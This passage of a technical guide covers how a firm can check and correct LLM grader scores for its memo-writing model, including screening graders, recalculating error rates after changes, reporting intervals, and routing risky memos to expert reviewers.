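The test is meaningful only if people agree with each other to some extent. In simulations, a grader that answered at random could pass when the people's alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. The accounting firm would also have to hire a third expert to use either test. A grader that passes can still score a model too high or too low, so the firm would need to correct the grader's score anyway.

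### Screening graders before the experts start

A firm with several possible graders can rule some out before it pays for labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a coaching model for dental hygiene students. They fine-tuned two small models and had five graders score them on seven qualities. Three graders ran on the team's own hardware, and two were commercial models.

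The screening first checks for missing, duplicated or constant scores. It then compares the local graders with the commercial ones, looks for signs that a grader favours its own model family, and tests whether the choice of coaching model depends on the grader. On six of the seven qualities, two local graders agreed with the commercial graders about as closely as the commercial graders agreed with each other. The screening also showed that some of one model's outputs had been cut off, and that one commercial grader reported hallucinations that no other grader found.

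These discoveries are useful and took no expert time. But all five graders could share a mistake, and DeShong and colleagues say that screening doesn't validate a grader. They have proposed a last stage, in which experts grade the answers without seeing the graders' scores, but haven't run it yet. The training and reference data came from Claude, and no expert had checked them. A firm should use screening to shorten its list of graders, then test the best one or two on the labelled memos.

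### When to repeat the test

Measuring p and q once and reusing them for every later version of the model is risky, because small changes in the rates can make the corrected score badly wrong. Suppose the firm measured p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 on its old model, and the new model is also right 90 percent of the time but writes more clearly, so the grader passes 95 percent of its right memos. The grader's score rises to 90.5 percent. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the new model's accuracy as (0.905 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4, or 101 percent.

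*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, for which the true results were known. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and grader | True difference | Grader's raw scores | Corrected with shared labels | Weighted correction, labels for each model |
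|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the shared labels made a wrong ranking look even more certain. With Mistral Large as the grader, the 95 percent interval put Gemma 19 to 49 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was the better model. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a Youden's J of 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Separate labels for each model ranked the two correctly but made the difference much too large, possibly because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma and a grader this poor can do little to correct for an unlucky sample.

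Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J for each model and comparing the values before sharing any labels. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still favoured Qwen when the models were practically tied.

How much the firm has to redo depends on what has changed.

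| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New version of the model under test | Have experts label a fresh random sample of its answers |
| New grader, new grader version or new prompt | Run it on the existing labelled answers and recalculate p, q and the correction |
| New type of question | Label a sample of answers to those questions and report them separately |
| New accounting standard or new criteria | Have experts recheck the references and old labels first |
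| No known change | Label a small random sample at regular intervals |

Changing the grader requires the least new work from experts, because their verdicts on the old memos still hold. But if the firm tries ten prompts on the same 100 memos and keeps the best, it has used those memos to choose the prompt and needs fresh ones for the final test. When the firm compares two versions of its model, experts should label both versions' answers to the same questions, and the firm should calculate the difference question by question so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

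The report should show how the firm reached its estimate. For the memos, it could read: "We estimate that 90 percent of memos are correct (95 percent interval 84 to 96). Two accountants labelled 100 randomly chosen memos from this model version, and the grader marked 900 more. On the labelled memos, the grader passed 81 of the 90 correct ones and failed 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. The uncorrected score was 86 percent." The report should also name the grader's version and explain that the interval includes uncertainty from sampling the memos but not from disagreement between accountants. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

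### Answers that experts should always read

Random samples are good for estimating a score but often miss rare, harmful errors. Whatever the grader's verdict, experts should also read every memo that could do serious harm if it were wrong, cites laws or standards the firm can't check automatically, or uses a valid method missing from the checklist. It is also worth having experts read memos on which the grader changes its verdict between runs or two graders disagree, and memos on topics where the grader failed its own exam, until the firm has written references for those topics.

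Each error can help reviewers find others. hamel.dev describes using the first two rounds of review to find errors, then searching for more cases likely to trigger them while still drawing some at random. If an expert finds one memo that ignores a lease's start date, the firm can pull out all the other leases that began partway through a year.

The firm has to leave the suspicious memos out when it calculates the model's average accuracy. Suppose experts find 90 of 100 random memos right, but only 20 of 40 suspicious ones. Pooling them would give 110 right out of 140, or 79 percent, even though the model's accuracy is still 90 percent.
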